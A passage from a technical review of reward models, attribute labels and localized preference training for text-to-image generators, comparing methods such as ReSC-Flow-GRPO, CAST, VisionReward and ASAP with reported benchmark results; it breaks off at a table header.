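*Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* tests gradient maps from CLIP, the model on which PickScore builds, against the prompt mismatches that annotators had marked. The correlation was 0.015, compared with 0.212 for a model trained on such marks. PickScore's gradients may be better than CLIP's, but this result is poor support for treating a large gradient as a sign that a region doesn't match the prompt.

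A direct test would be to train with the map reversed, or with its values shuffled among the patches. Yang and colleagues report neither.

### Faster training on GenEval

The team trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval's simple prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions. The table gives the results they report.

| Method | Training steps | GenEval score |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 0.63 |
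| Flow-GRPO | 2,000 | 0.69 |
| Flow-GRPO | 4,800 | 0.92 |
| DiffusionNFT | 1,700 | 0.94 |
| ReSC-Flow-GRPO | 1,800 | 0.95 |

ReSC-Flow-GRPO is clearly faster than Flow-GRPO here, but its final score does not improve on published results. Liu and colleagues had already reached 0.95 with Flow-GRPO, and *DiffusionNFT* (2025) reports 0.98 within 1,000 steps.

Yang and colleagues got most of the speedup from splitting the likelihood by patch. Training sped up substantially even when they kept a uniform advantage, and adding the credit map improved the test score without markedly changing the speed.

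The reward in the 0.95 run was the GenEval score alone. That score comes from fixed rules applied to the output of an object detector, which *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) identifies as Mask2Former, and it has no usable gradient. The team therefore took the gradients from PickScore and ImageReward, which had no part in the advantage. So the map shows where those two models are sensitive, and not where the image won or lost its GenEval points. If a prompt asks for four clocks and the image has three, the advantage reflects the wrong count, but the map may put the credit anywhere. (In a second run, without the usual technique for strengthening the prompt's influence during generation, all three scores made up the reward, and the result was 0.94.)

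PickScore is a doubtful guide to such errors. *CAST* (Yu and Lu, 2026) compared it with GenEval 2 on 307,772 images from four strong generators. GenEval 2 is a harder successor to GenEval that checks each element of a prompt. The two measures agreed on which of two images was better only 52.5% to 56.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Yang and colleagues did not measure local artifacts. Besides GenEval, they report PickScore in a separate experiment and show example images. A high GenEval score can accompany worse pictures. Liu and colleagues got 0.95 both with and without the KL penalty, but all five of their other quality scores were lower without it. GenEval also has little room left to measure improvement. *EPIC* (2026) describes an audit of 227 images from another method that GenEval had marked as failures. GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them to be correct. At a score of 0.95, many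 of the remaining failures may be the detector's mistakes.

### A warning from language models

Comparing methods by training steps can mislead. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this for text in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, where they trained small language models on mathematics problems. Ordinary GRPO gives every token of a solution the same credit. For their main dense reward, they cut each solution at five points, had the model finish it four times from each cut, and credited each segment with the change in success rate across it.

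On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this dense reward scored 1.5 percentage points higher than ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates. But its extra continuations used 91% of all generated tokens. With the same number of tokens, ordinary GRPO could make 584 updates instead of 50, and it finished 14.3 points ahead. With the same training time, it finished 7.8 points ahead.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to ReSC-Flow-GRPO, because it generates no extra images. Computing the gradients of both reward models adds about a quarter of a second for 16 images on an A100 GPU. The text study also tested a dense reward that needs less compute, which is a closer parallel to ReSC-Flow-GRPO. It predicted the success rate from the model's internal state, without generating any continuations, and its accuracy was within two points of ordinary GRPO's with the same number of tokens.

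Singh and colleagues also found that a dense reward's update pointed in the direction that would improve accuracy, with a cosine of 0.84 for the part that only a dense reward can add. Yet training with it brought no clear gain at a low weight and lowered accuracy by 12.4 points at a high one. A credit map that looks sensible is even weaker evidence that training will help. In the same study, doubling the learning rate of ordinary GRPO on one model raised accuracy by 1.9 points, as much as the most successful intervention, a better choice of training prompts. Yang and colleagues note that splitting the likelihood changes how the trainer clips its updates, so a Flow-GRPO run with retuned settings would be a useful control for their method too.

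### A separate score for each part of the prompt

A map can also come from attention, the weights a network uses to link the words of a prompt to places in the image. *STAR* (Shen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the generator's own attention to give a larger share of the advantage to regions linked to the prompt's key words. It scored 0.976 on GenEval, against 0.95 for Flow-GRPO. Building a separate map for each element of the prompt and then combining the maps brought no further gain, since separate maps can add little when there is only one score to distribute.

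CAST also has separate scores, one for each fact in the prompt. Yu and Lu build each training prompt from a graph of objects, counts, attributes and relations, so they know in advance which facts to check. A frozen VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, answers a question about each fact, and the fact's score is the probability the VLM assigns to the correct answer. In another pass, the VLM processes the image with the prompt placed where its answer would normally go. The attention from the words that state a fact to each part of the image is scaled to an average of 1 and used as that fact's map.

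Each fact k gets its own group-relative advantage A_k. The advantage at patch p is the sum over all facts,

M(p) = Σ A_k × w_k(p),

where w_k(p) is the value of the fact's map at that patch. Suppose that the woman's image has an advantage of −1.0 for "the coat is red" and +0.5 for "she is holding a racket", and that each map is 2.8 at the relevant patch and 0.4 at the other three.

| Patch | Coat | Racket | Total |
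|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and racket | −0.4 | +1.4 | +1.0 |
| Face | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Wall | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Blue coat | −2.8 | +0.2 | −2.6 |

Training now discourages the blue coat and encourages the racket in the same picture. ReSC-Flow-GRPO can't do that, because a credit between 0 and 1 never changes the sign of the advantage.

Yu and Lu tested the two parts of CAST separately on FLUX.2-dev, which scored 83.16 out of 100 on GenEval 2 before training.

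| Advantage | Map | GenEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| One per image | None | 84.54 |
| One per image | All attention combined | 84.91 |
| One per fact | None | 85.12 |
| One per fact | Maps shuffled among the facts | 85.00 |
| One per fact | Each fact's own map | 85.95 |

Separate scores without a map add 0.58 points, a map without separate scores adds 0.37, and the full method adds 1.41. The most informative control is shuffling the maps, which does no better than having no map, so the benefit depends on matching each score to the right place. This result is much better evidence for local credit than anything in the ReSC-Flow-GRPO experiments, although the effect is small. The standard deviations, between 0.10 and 0.16, come from generating the test images four times, so they don't cover differences between training runs.

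The same VLM scores the images in training and in the GenEval 2 test, so part of the gain could come from adapting to the VLM's errors. On Qwen-Image-Bench, a test of overall quality, CAST raised the score from 52.84 to 53.44. The maps required little extra compute. Training took 32.9 GPU-hours, compared with 32.4 for Flow-GRPO with the same questions combined into one reward.

CAST is less suited to fingers and letter strokes. Yu and Lu found that generators fix the layout of a picture in roughly the first 10% to 20% of denoising and mostly refine details afterwards. They apply training updates only to steps in that early period, which makes sense for counts and positions but leaves out the steps that draw fine detail. The same network handles every step, so some of the learning may carry over to the later ones.

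### Defects that the reward doesn't register

The fused hand gets an advantage of +1.20 in the first worked example because the whole-image score was good and the gradient at the hand was small. It gets +1.0 in the second because the VLM found the racket and no question was about fingers. Both methods would therefore train the generator to draw more fused hands.

The main objection to deriving local feedback from an existing reward is that the reward may miss the flaw altogether. If a reward model responds the same way to a good hand and a fused one, its score and gradient are the same for both, and no map computed from them can reveal the difference. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about lettering in *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas*, and warn that training may reinforce a failure that the reward can't distinguish from success. Existing rewards often miss artifacts,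 so the objection applies to much of what developers would want to fix.

It has less force in cases of dilution, where the hand does affect the reward model's score but other differences between the images affect it more. A separate question about the hand would have its own advantage, normalised to the same scale as the others, and a map could apply that advantage to the right patches. But someone has to think of the question, and the judge has to be able to answer it.

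Hu and colleagues instead trained a new reward model that finds each piece of text in an image and scores its spelling and character shapes separately. The trainer then compares the same word across the images in a group, even if its position changes. *SpatialFlow-GRPO* (2026) takes a related approach to image editing, using a reward model that scores each edited region. These methods can penalise a local flaw directly, but Hu and colleagues had to train their model on examples with dense labels showing where the text is and which characters are malformed.

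## Scoring attributes separately on a fixed labelling budget

If a reward model fails to detect a fused hand, annotators have to supply new information about hands. They can do this by drawing boxes, which takes about two minutes per image. Scoring an attribute should be faster, because the annotator only answers a question without marking a location. Unlike a preference vote, the answer shouldn't depend on the image's lighting or composition.

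But every extra question costs money that could have paid for another overall judgement. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of whether attribute scores are worth the extra money. When the target was real human ratings, a reward model trained on one overall score per image beat models that also learned from up to twelve attributes.

### Twelve attributes against one score

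The attribute-based reward model works in two stages. A small neural network first predicts the attribute scores s₁ to s_M from the image and its prompt. A logistic regression then combines them into an overall score:

R = σ(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_M s_M + b).

In an invented example, "distorted" has a weight of −2, "photorealistic" has a weight of +1 and b is 0. An image that scores 0.9 for "distorted" and 0.8 for "photorealistic" gets an overall score of σ(−1.0), or 0.27. If its distortion score were 0.1, it would get σ(0.6), or 0.65. The change can be explained from the weights and attribute scores. Researchers call this design a concept bottleneck model, because the image can affect the overall score only through the named attributes. The comparison model used the same kind of network to predict the overall score directly.

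The data consisted of about 5,000 images from DALL-E and Stable Diffusion, two image generators. Nine people rated each image from 1 to 4 for how well it suited a particular purpose, such as a phone background, a T-shirt or a slide. The team averaged the nine ratings, converted the average into "good" or "bad", and trained on half of the prompts.

The attribute labels came from software instead of people. PaLI, a vision-language model from 2022, classified each image by whether it was distorted, photorealistic, bright, captivating, chaotic, visually compelling, disturbing or funny. VQ², a question-answering method, provided four more labels, on whether the image matched the objects, properties, actions and relations in the prompt.

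Collins and colleagues measured how often each reward model scored a good image above a bad one. The model trained only on overall scores beat the two-stage model when both were trained on the same number of images. It also won at equal labelling cost, if each attribute costs as much to label as an overall score. The first result is more surprising, because the two-stage model learned its weights from the same overall scores and had the attribute labels as well. One possible reason is that the two-stage model reduces the image to twelve numbers and loses whatever they don't capture.

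The winner's lead disappeared when the team used both models to choose among newly generated images. Three people judged each of 194 image pairs on which the models disagreed. They preferred the overall-score model's choice 25.6% of the time and the attribute model's choice 24.9% of the time, and were unsure in the rest. Asked which image looked more distorted, they named the overall-score model's choice 36.9% of the time and the attribute model's 31.8%. That gap is about 1.5 standard errors, so it is at most weak evidence that the attribute labels helped the model avoid visible flaws.

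### What the budget buys

If scoring one attribute costs the same as giving one overall score, the budget for 12,000 overall scores covers all 12 attribute scores for 1,000 images. The two-stage model also needs an overall score for each image, which reduces the number of images to 923.

The assumption that every judgement costs the same is rough. In the pairwise comparisons, people took an average of 52.7 seconds for an overall judgement and 56.1 seconds to judge distortion, but only 13 to 24 seconds for each of the other seven image attributes. The table shows how many images the same budget covers under each assumption. The last two rows have no second figure because Collins and colleagues did not time questions about how well an image matches its prompt.

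| Labels for each image | Images at equal cost per label | Images at the measured times |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Distortion | 12,000 | about 11,300 |
| Eight image attributes | 1,500 | about 3,400 |
| Eight image attributes and overall score | 1,333 | about 2,600 |
| Twelve attributes | 1,000 | – |
| Twelve attributes and overall score | 923 | – |

Assuming that every judgement takes the same time therefore overstates the labelling time for the eight image attributes by more than a factor of two. However, distortion, the attribute closest to malformed hands and objects, took slightly longer to score than the overall judgement. Asking annotators about flaws may be faster than having them draw boxes around the flaws, but it isn't faster than voting.

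Whether to buy fewer, richer labels depends on what the reward model is for. In the worked example near the start, detecting the effect of a better hand took about 177 votes. If a direct question about the hand gets the right answer 90% of the time, the same formula gives 1/0.4², or about six labels, so one direct answer is worth about 28 votes. A developer who cares about hands could pay for all thirteen labels per image and still learn more about hands from the same budget.

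For predicting overall scores, training on overall scores has the advantage over training on separate attribute scores, because each label is a direct example of what the model must predict. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* mainly tested this kind of prediction, so its result is good evidence about predicting general satisfaction but weak evidence about fine detail.

### A target made from known attributes

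Collins and colleagues suggest four possible explanations for the negative result:

- The human scores may be a poor target, because they average ratings for different purposes.
- The labels from PaLI and VQ² may not match human judgement.
- The two-stage model may be too simple to use the extra information.
- Attribute scores may simply add nothing to an overall score in this setting.

In a second experiment, they replaced the human score with a rule whose inputs they knew. A decision tree used PaLI's answers about whether an image was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic to label it good or bad. They then trained the same kinds of reward model on these labels, using the images but not the prompts.

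This time, the two-stage model trained on scores for the three attributes in the tree beat the model trained directly on the tree's verdicts. Adding the remaining attributes made little difference. Training only on attributes outside the tree sharply reduced performance, and the model relied on near-substitutes such as "captivating" for "visually compelling".

Attribute scores can therefore add information, and the two-stage model is complex enough to use it. The second experiment best supports the explanation that the first set of labels was unsuitable, either because PaLI misjudged the images or because people cared about attributes that weren't on the list. It can't distinguish between these two possibilities, because it treated PaLI's answers as correct by definition. It also removed the averaging of human ratings, so those averages may also have been a poor target in the first experiment.

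Even with the right three attributes, the model did not get a perfect score. Collins and colleagues suspect the image features were the cause. These came from existing models and stayed frozen, so the attribute labels couldn't improve them.

### Three million answers from trained annotators

In *VisionReward*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) paid people for attribute labels and trained a whole VLM on them. Annotators rated 48,000 images on up to 18 aspects, including composition, lighting, bodies, faces and hands, by picking a level on a scale for each. The scale for hands runs from "perfect" through "mostly correct" and "minor errors" to "serious errors", with a separate option for images without hands.

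Software then converts each choice into answers to yes/no questions. If the annotator picks "mostly correct" for human hands, for example, the answer to "Are the human hands perfect?" is no, but the answers to whether they are essentially correct, free of obvious errors and free of serious errors are all yes. The 61 questions are the same for every image, unlike those in the Arena team's checklists. They yield 3 million answers from at most about 860,000 human choices. Annotators were consistent on 89% of the answers.

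Many questions had far more answers of one kind than the other, so the team balanced the answers and fine-tuned a VLM called CogVLM2 on the remaining 97,680. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on test questions about fidelity, which covers details, bodies, faces and hands, from 53.1% to 80.9%. GPT-4o reached 61.9%. If GPT-4o was that unreliable, PaLI's answers in the earlier study probably contained many errors too.

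To turn the answers into a reward, Xu and colleagues add up the weights of all questions that get a yes:

R = Σ wᵢ × aᵢ, where aᵢ is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

They fit the weights to human votes by logistic regression, which amounts to a Bradley-Terry model with the answers as features. Each question describes something desirable, so they set any negative weight to zero. Fitting the weights takes few votes. With 200 pairs, the reward predicted 77.6% of votes in a test set from HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2. Accuracy rose to 81.3% with 4,000 pairs and did not improve further with 8,000.

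The next table compares the final model with rewards learned from votes. The last column uses 500 pairs that the team collected itself, leaving out pairs on which people had no preference.

| Reward model | Accuracy on HPDv2 | Accuracy on the team's own pairs |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 79.8% | 57.6% |
| HPSv2 | 83.3% | 55.6% |
| MPS | 83.5% | 50.7% |
| VisionReward | 81.7% | 59.5% |

VisionReward's lead in the last column is too small to mean much with 500 pairs, so on images it predicts votes about as well as the older models. (On longer videos it was clearly better, at 72.1% against 62.5% for HPSv2.)

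Xu and colleagues also used the reward to choose training pairs for DPO. They kept a pair only if one image scored at least as high as the other on every broad dimension, so that better lighting couldn't offset lower fidelity. In human comparisons, the generator SDXL did better after training on these pairs than on pairs ranked by HPSv2 or on the votes in Pick-a-Pic.

The learned weights for hand quality are small. In the tables of Xu and colleagues, the question about whether the image shows what the prompt asked for has a weight of 2.354, while the question about perfect hands has a weight of 0.072 and the other three questions about hand quality have a weight of zero. Taken at face value, these weights imply that an image with perfect hands would win only σ(0.072), or 51.8%, of votes against an otherwise equal image without them.

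Part of the reason may be that the model is still poor at judging hands. It was right 90.2% of the time on whether hands were perfect, but only 25.8% on whether they were essentially correct and 38.0% on whether they avoided obvious errors. Voters may also have cared little about hands, and many of the pairs presumably contained none. Whatever the reason, fitting the weights to votes brings back the dilution that the separate labels had removed. But a developer can see the small weight and raise it manually, which is impossible in a network that outputs only an overall score.

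### Training on lists of strengths and weaknesses

*Beyond Binary Preference* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator directly on attribute labels, without a reward model. The team worked with experts to draw up 246 pairs of positive and negative attributes for paintings, under seven headings such as composition, colour and brushwork. An AI agent used these criteria to label 10,277 paintings. A painting can have both strengths and weaknesses, such as a circular composition in which nothing breaks up the circle.

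The team first fine-tuned an auxiliary generator on paintings whose captions included both lists, so that it learned how each attribute looks. To train the final generator, they add noise to a painting and have the auxiliary generator predict that noise under different captions. From these predictions they compute two targets:

preferred = (1 − ω) × prediction(weaknesses) + ω × prediction(prompt and strengths)

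rejected = (1 − ω) × prediction(no caption) + ω × prediction(prompt, strengths and weaknesses).

The constant ω is greater than 1, so the preferred target lies beyond the prediction for the strengths. At ω = 2, it is twice that prediction minus the prediction for the weaknesses. A version of the DPO loss then moves the final generator toward the preferred target and away from the rejected one. The final generator receives only the ordinary prompt, so users don't have to list the strengths they want. Both targets come from the same noisy painting, so the method needs no second image and no vote.

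The agent counted an average of 5.84 negative attributes per picture for SDXL, 5.79 after ordinary DPO and 5.18 after the new method. For FLUX, the averages were 5.12, 4.40 and 3.78. Because the same agent had labelled the training data, human judgements are better evidence. Ten people with a background in art or design preferred the new method's pictures to those from DPO 63.5% of the time for SDXL and 84.1% of the time for FLUX.

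Meng and colleagues also tested how detailed the labels need to be. Training SDXL on a single score that averaged the seven headings left the count of negative attributes at 5.84. A simple win-or-lose label for each heading reduced it to 5.27, and the full lists reduced it to 5.18. So most of the improvement came from keeping the seven headings separate, and the extra detail in the full lists added little on this measure. The number of paintings mattered more, as the count fell only to 5.77 with a tenth of them.

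### Reasons written after the vote

A developer who already has votes can also have a VLM write the reasons for them. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, call their version of this pipeline PARROT. It has four steps:

1. A large "teacher" VLM, Qwen3-VL-32B, receives the prompt, both images and the human verdict. It compares the images in writing and gives each a score from 1 to 4 for match to the prompt, physical and visual quality, and any rendered text. Edited images also get a score for how well they preserve the original.
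2. The teacher receives only its written comparison, without the verdict, and has to name the preferred image. If it names the wrong one, the pipeline discards the comparison. About 72% survive.
3. The teacher scores each image on its own, with the surviving comparison as a hint.
4. A smaller "student" VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, learns to write the comparisons and scores without seeing the verdict.

The justification is a lower bound on how well the student predicts votes. If x is the pair of images with its prompt, y the vote and z the written reasons, then

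log P(y | x) ≥ E[log P(y | x, z)] − KL( q(z | x, y) ‖ P(z | x) ).

q is the teacher's distribution over reasons given the vote, P is the student's distribution, and E averages over reasons drawn from q. The first term is high when the reasons are enough to recover the vote, which the filter in step 2 checks. The last term shrinks in step 4 as the student learns to produce the teacher's reasons without the vote as input.

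Showing the vote to the teacher made a large difference. On a benchmark of 1,000 pairs of generated images, the student predicted 64.2% of human preferences, while a student that copied the teacher's judgements without this use of votes predicted 57.4%. The student scored 59.4% before training, the teacher scored 64.1%, and UnifiedReward scored 59.8%.

PARROT started from about 80,000 votes and kept about 57,600, while UnifiedReward used more than a million, so the claim of 10 to 20 times less data holds for that comparison. But EditReward, a reward model for image editing, used 200,000 pairs, less than seven times PARROT's 30,000 editing pairs. The count also leaves out what the teacher learned in its own training, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge as one source of the saving.

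Using the student as the reward raised FLUX.1-dev's score on an updated version of UniGenBench from 60.97 to 70.34. Using the larger teacher directly as a judge gave 66.53, and MultiReward, which outputs only a single number, gave 60.12. The results for small details were mixed. The score for rendered text rose from 32.2 to 52.6 on FLUX.1-dev, but fell from 15.2 to 10.1 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

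For this training, the team averaged the attribute scores with equal weights. When a prompt doesn't ask for text, a one-point drop in physical quality therefore lowers the reward by half a point, a far larger penalty than VisionReward gives to bad hands. But the student has to detect the bad hand for the penalty to apply, and PARROT provides limited help with that. If a voter overlooked the hand, nothing in the vote prompts the teacher to mention it. The filter doesn't check the images, so if the teacher wrongly reports a sixth finger in the losing image, the comparison can still pass.

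### Why the later results look better

| Work | Source of the attribute labels | Attributes | What learns from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues | PaLI and VQ² | 12 | A small network on frozen features |
| Xu and colleagues | Trained annotators | 61 yes/no questions | A fine-tuned VLM |
| Meng and colleagues | An AI agent using experts' criteria | 246 pairs | The generator itself |
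| Wang and colleagues | A VLM that knows the vote | 3, or 4 for edits | A fine-tuned VLM |

The later projects had better labels and trained much more capable models on them, which removes two likely causes of the earlier failure. Two of the projects also avoid the trade-off between 12,000 overall scores and 1,000 fully labelled images, because they don't pay people to label each attribute. Instead, Meng and colleagues had experts write the criteria, and Wang and colleagues used computation.

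Only VisionReward relied on human attribute labels at scale. It used about 860,000 choices, close enough to the 800,000 annotations behind HPSv2 for a rough comparison. The two models predict votes about equally well, even though VisionReward builds on a much larger base model. This fits Collins and colleagues' finding that attribute scores are an inefficient way to predict overall preference. The attribute labels improved recognition of particular flaws, which their main test didn't measure.

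A developer with a fixed budget might therefore do best to label separately only the attributes that votes capture poorly. If answers took as long as they did in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, the money for 12,000 overall judgements would pay for 4,000 votes, enough to fit VisionReward's weights, and about 7,500 answers about distortion. The developer could then set the weight on distortion directly instead of learning it from the votes. None of the four teams tested such a split.

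## Damaging one body part to make a training pair

A developer who adds a defect to a good picture knows where it is and which version is better, so annotators don't have to look for it. The two versions form a matched pair, without most of the differences in light, style and composition that outweigh a badly drawn hand when people vote on ordinary pairs. In *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) made more than 10,000 such pairs of pictures of people and used them to train two image generators with a form of DPO. They call the method ASAP (Alignment via Synthetic Anatomical Preferences).

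### From a checked image to a damaged copy

Each pair starts with an existing picture of a person. Software extracts the pose skeleton, a stick figure of joints and the connections between them, and a VLM expands the picture's caption. A version of FLUX that accepts skeletons as input then draws a new picture from the skeleton and the expanded caption. Annotators throw out pictures with implausible anatomy, and each remaining picture becomes the preferred image of a pair.

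A program then makes the rejected image by damaging one region of the preferred one. It does this in one of two ways:

- **Repainting.** A segmentation model outlines the target, such as a hand, and an inpainting model redraws only that area, with an instruction to introduce an anatomical error.
- **Altering the skeleton.** The program changes joints or connections in the skeleton, and the generator redraws the picture from the altered skeleton and the same caption.

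The program stores a mask of the damaged region and the type of error, so nobody has to draw a box.

People still have to check the results. Eleven trained annotators screened about 25,000 candidate pairs and kept a pair only if the preferred image had plausible anatomy and good overall quality, the damaged one had a clearly visible error, and the rest of the picture had stayed much the same. They kept 10,652 pairs, or 42.6%. Li and colleagues don't report how long this took. If one person checked each pair for an assumed 30 seconds, the screening would take about 210 hours, a fifth of the time annotators spent drawing the boxes in SDG-30K.

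The damage is mostly local by two standard measures. SSIM, which is 1 for identical images, averaged 0.983 outside the mask and 0.532 inside. LPIPS, which is 0 for identical images, averaged 0.011 outside and 0.345 inside. Pairs made by altering the skeleton may match less closely than the repainted ones because the whole picture is redrawn, but the team doesn't give separate figures.

### Four kinds of pairs, one training method

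Li and colleagues compared their damaged synthetic images with three other kinds of pairs. Ordinary pairs consist of two images generated independently from the same prompt. Best-against-worst pairs consist of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring images from a larger pool. The third kind pairs real photographs of people with copies damaged in the same way as the synthetic images. The team used plain DPO each time, with the same prompts, number of pairs and training settings.

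A reward model, not people, ranked the ordinary pairs and the best-against-worst pairs.

The test was HAF-Bench, the team's own set of 500 prompts about body parts, gestures, contact between body parts, contact with objects, and full-body poses. Gemini 3 Pro passed or failed each image for anatomy, and the error rate is the share that failed. Gemini also compared each trained generator's images with the untrained generator's. The table summarises those comparisons as (wins + ties) / (losses + ties), which is above 1 when the trained generator wins more often than it loses.

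| Training pairs | FLUX.1-dev: error rate | FLUX.1-dev: win index | SDXL: error rate | SDXL: win index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.417 | 1.00 | 0.873 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary pairs | 0.415 | 0.98 | 0.823 | 1.13 |
| Best against worst | 0.371 | 1.05 | 0.804 | 1.31 |
| Damaged real photographs | 0.356 | 1.08 | 0.783 | 1.43 |
| Damaged synthetic images | 0.293 | 1.13 | 0.775 | 1.49 |

On FLUX.1-dev, training on the ordinary pairs had no measurable effect on anatomy, while training on pairs made by damaging synthetic images removed about 30% of the failures. Each rate averages five images per prompt, so its standard error is roughly 0.01. Synthetic images therefore clearly outperformed real photographs on FLUX.1-dev, but the difference on SDXL is too small to distinguish from noise. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to synthetic images being closer to what a generator produces.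 That fits the difference between the two generators, because the preferred images were generated by a version of FLUX and may be almost as unlike SDXL's own output as photographs are.

The result for ordinary pairs is weak evidence about human votes, because the reward model may have been unable to tell good hands from bad ones. People who vote on anatomy alone might do much better. *We Still See Broken Limbs* (Käs, Schönherr and Leibe, 2026) collected 10,000 such votes and trained scoring models to predict them, but the ASAP comparison has no pairs based on votes about anatomy.

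The damaged synthetic pairs also benefited from human screening, and some of the gain comes from the preferred images alone. When the team fine-tuned the generators on only those images, the error rate fell to 0.391 on FLUX.1-dev and 0.820 on SDXL. These drops are about a fifth of the improvement from DPO on FLUX.1-dev and about half of it on SDXL.

### How DPO can harm the rest of the picture

Plain DPO on the damaged synthetic images also reduced the overall quality of FLUX.1-dev's pictures. HPSv3 fell from 10.307 to 9.680, and PickScore, HPSv2.1 and Aesthetic Score also fell, though ImageReward rose slightly. Li and colleagues write that plain DPO consistently degrades quality, but on SDXL all five scores rose slightly.

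The cause probably lies in what DPO measures. Let L(x) be the generator's average error when it predicts the noise that the trainer mixed into image x, and let L₀(x) be the same error for the frozen starting model. (FLUX predicts a combination of noise and image, but the reasoning is the same.) For a preferred image w and a rejected image l, the preference gap is

gap = [L₀(w) − L(w)] − [L₀(l) − L(l)].

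The gap is the generator's improvement on the preferred image minus its improvement on the rejected one. DPO minimises −log σ(β × gap), so it always favours a larger gap.

DPO training can widen the gap between a generator's errors on the two images while making both errors larger. Suppose both errors start at 0.200, and training raises the error on the preferred image to 0.205 and the error on the damaged one to 0.225. The gap grows from 0 to 0.225 − 0.205 = 0.020, so the DPO loss falls.

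*Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) addresses this by multiplying the rejected image's gradient by a factor λ. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two errors. A small training step changes the preferred image's error in proportion to −(‖g_w‖² − λ g_w·g_l), so the error doesn't rise as long as

λ g_w·g_l ≤ ‖g_w‖².

The two gradients in a matched pair point in nearly the same direction, so plain DPO (λ = 1) can break this condition if the damaged image's gradient is even slightly larger.

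Matched pairs might protect the undamaged part of the picture. Reddy, Malhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Di3PO* that where the two images are identical, the generator's predictions are nearly identical too, so the images' contributions to the update cancel there.

In *DenseDPO*, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) tested whether that holds. They converted 5,195 real images to the 128 × 128 grid on which FLUX works, then blurred the central 32 × 32 patch, a sixteenth of the area, at four strengths. They added the same noise to the clean and blurred copies and had FLUX.1-dev make its usual prediction for each. The two copies are identical outside the patch, so the correct prediction there is too. But the error there was larger for the blurred copy, and more so with stronger blur. The network uses the whole image for every prediction, so damage in one place worsens its predictions elsewhere.

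A small difference of this kind is enough to push training the wrong way. Suppose the prediction at one point on an undamaged wall is off by 0.10 for the clean copy and by 0.12, in the same direction, for the damaged one. This point contributes 0.10² − 0.12² = −0.0044 to the quantity that DPO lowers. If an update increases both errors by 0.01, the contribution falls to 0.11² − 0.13² = −0.0048, so DPO favours the update even though it makes the generator worse at drawing the wall.

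The blur test measured errors in a generator that had not been trained on the blurred pairs, so it shows the mechanism but not how much harm it does. Wu and colleagues also have some evidence from training. They made pairs of videos by adding different noise to the same real clip and having a generator restore it, so both versions had similar motion and layout. After DPO on these pairs, the VisionReward score for visual quality was 0.341, compared with 0.371 after DPO on pairs of independently generated videos. They then had annotators compare the two versions second by second and left tied seconds out of the loss, which raised the score to 0.376. The similar pairs were also less varied, which may explain part of the gap between 0.371 and 0.341.

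### Weighting the damaged region and limiting the gap

ASAP changes the DPO loss in two ways. It first uses the mask to give the damaged region more influence. When computing L(x), the trainer multiplies the squared error at each location by

1 + αM,

where M is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside. With α = 10, the damaged region gets 11 times the weight of the rest. The preference gap has the same formula as before, with these weighted errors in place of the ordinary ones.

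This weighting reduces the influence of the undamaged region but doesn't remove it. If a hand covers 5% of the picture, it gets 0.05 × 11 / (0.05 × 11 + 0.95), or 37% of the total weight. The other 63% goes to the undamaged region, where the blur test suggests that DPO can do harm.

The other change is a finite target for the gap. The trainer minimises

loss = (gap − τ)²,

a form that Li and colleagues adapt from work by Azar and colleagues in 2024. The slope of this loss is 2(gap − τ). It reaches zero when the gap equals τ, and a gap above τ pulls the generator back.

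Under plain DPO, the slope is −β σ(−β × gap), which shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero. With β = 100, the team's default for FLUX.1-dev, the slope at a gap of 0.01 (the team's value for τ) is still 54% of its initial size. With β = 500, it is about 1% of its initial size at the same gap, so a large β acts as a kind of soft limit. This may explain the team's results when it tried β at 20, 100 and 500 and stopped training at 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 steps. A larger β or an earlier stop generally preserved more quality but corrected less anatomy, and none of these settings matched ASAP's balance between the two.

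The next table shows what each change contributes on FLUX.1-dev.

| Training loss | Error rate | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.417 | 10.307 |
| Plain DPO | 0.293 | 9.680 |
| Region weighting only | 0.283 | 9.717 |
| Finite target only | 0.337 | 10.355 |
| Both (ASAP) | 0.289 | 10.360 |

The finite target restores general quality but loses about a third of the anatomical gain. Adding region weighting recovers nearly all of that gain. ASAP improves quality over plain DPO, but the two error rates (0.293 and 0.289) are too close to tell apart.

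Region weighting alone hardly improves quality. If the harm came mainly from the undamaged region, the weighting should have a larger effect, but the test isn't conclusive because so much of the weight stays outside the mask. The team doesn't report a run with no weight outside the mask, which would settle the question.

With τ at 0.001 or below, the generator corrected too little anatomy, and at 0.1 or above, the HPSv3 score dropped substantially with little further gain in anatomy. The team seems to have chosen τ on the same benchmark it uses for its main results, which may make those results slightly optimistic. On 1,250 prompts from Human-Art, a separate dataset, ASAP lowered FLUX.1-dev's error rate by 21%, from 0.223 to 0.176, compared with a 31% reduction on HAF-Bench. It also raised the HPSv3 score on Human-Art from 10.140 to 10.215.

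### Gemini's verdicts and people's

Gemini 3 Pro raised many false alarms when asked to list artifacts in SDG-30K, but for HAF-Bench it has much stricter instructions to flag only severe errors that are physically impossible and immediately visible, ignore minor artifacts and background figures, and answer "no" if unsure. An image fails if it shows a clearly visible sixth finger, but not if it only has a slightly misshapen finger. The error rate therefore measures the share of images with at least one severe error, regardless of how many each image contains.

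Eleven people also judged images from the full benchmark, and their error rates fell as well.

| Judge | FLUX.1-dev | FLUX.1-dev with ASAP | SDXL | SDXL with ASAP |
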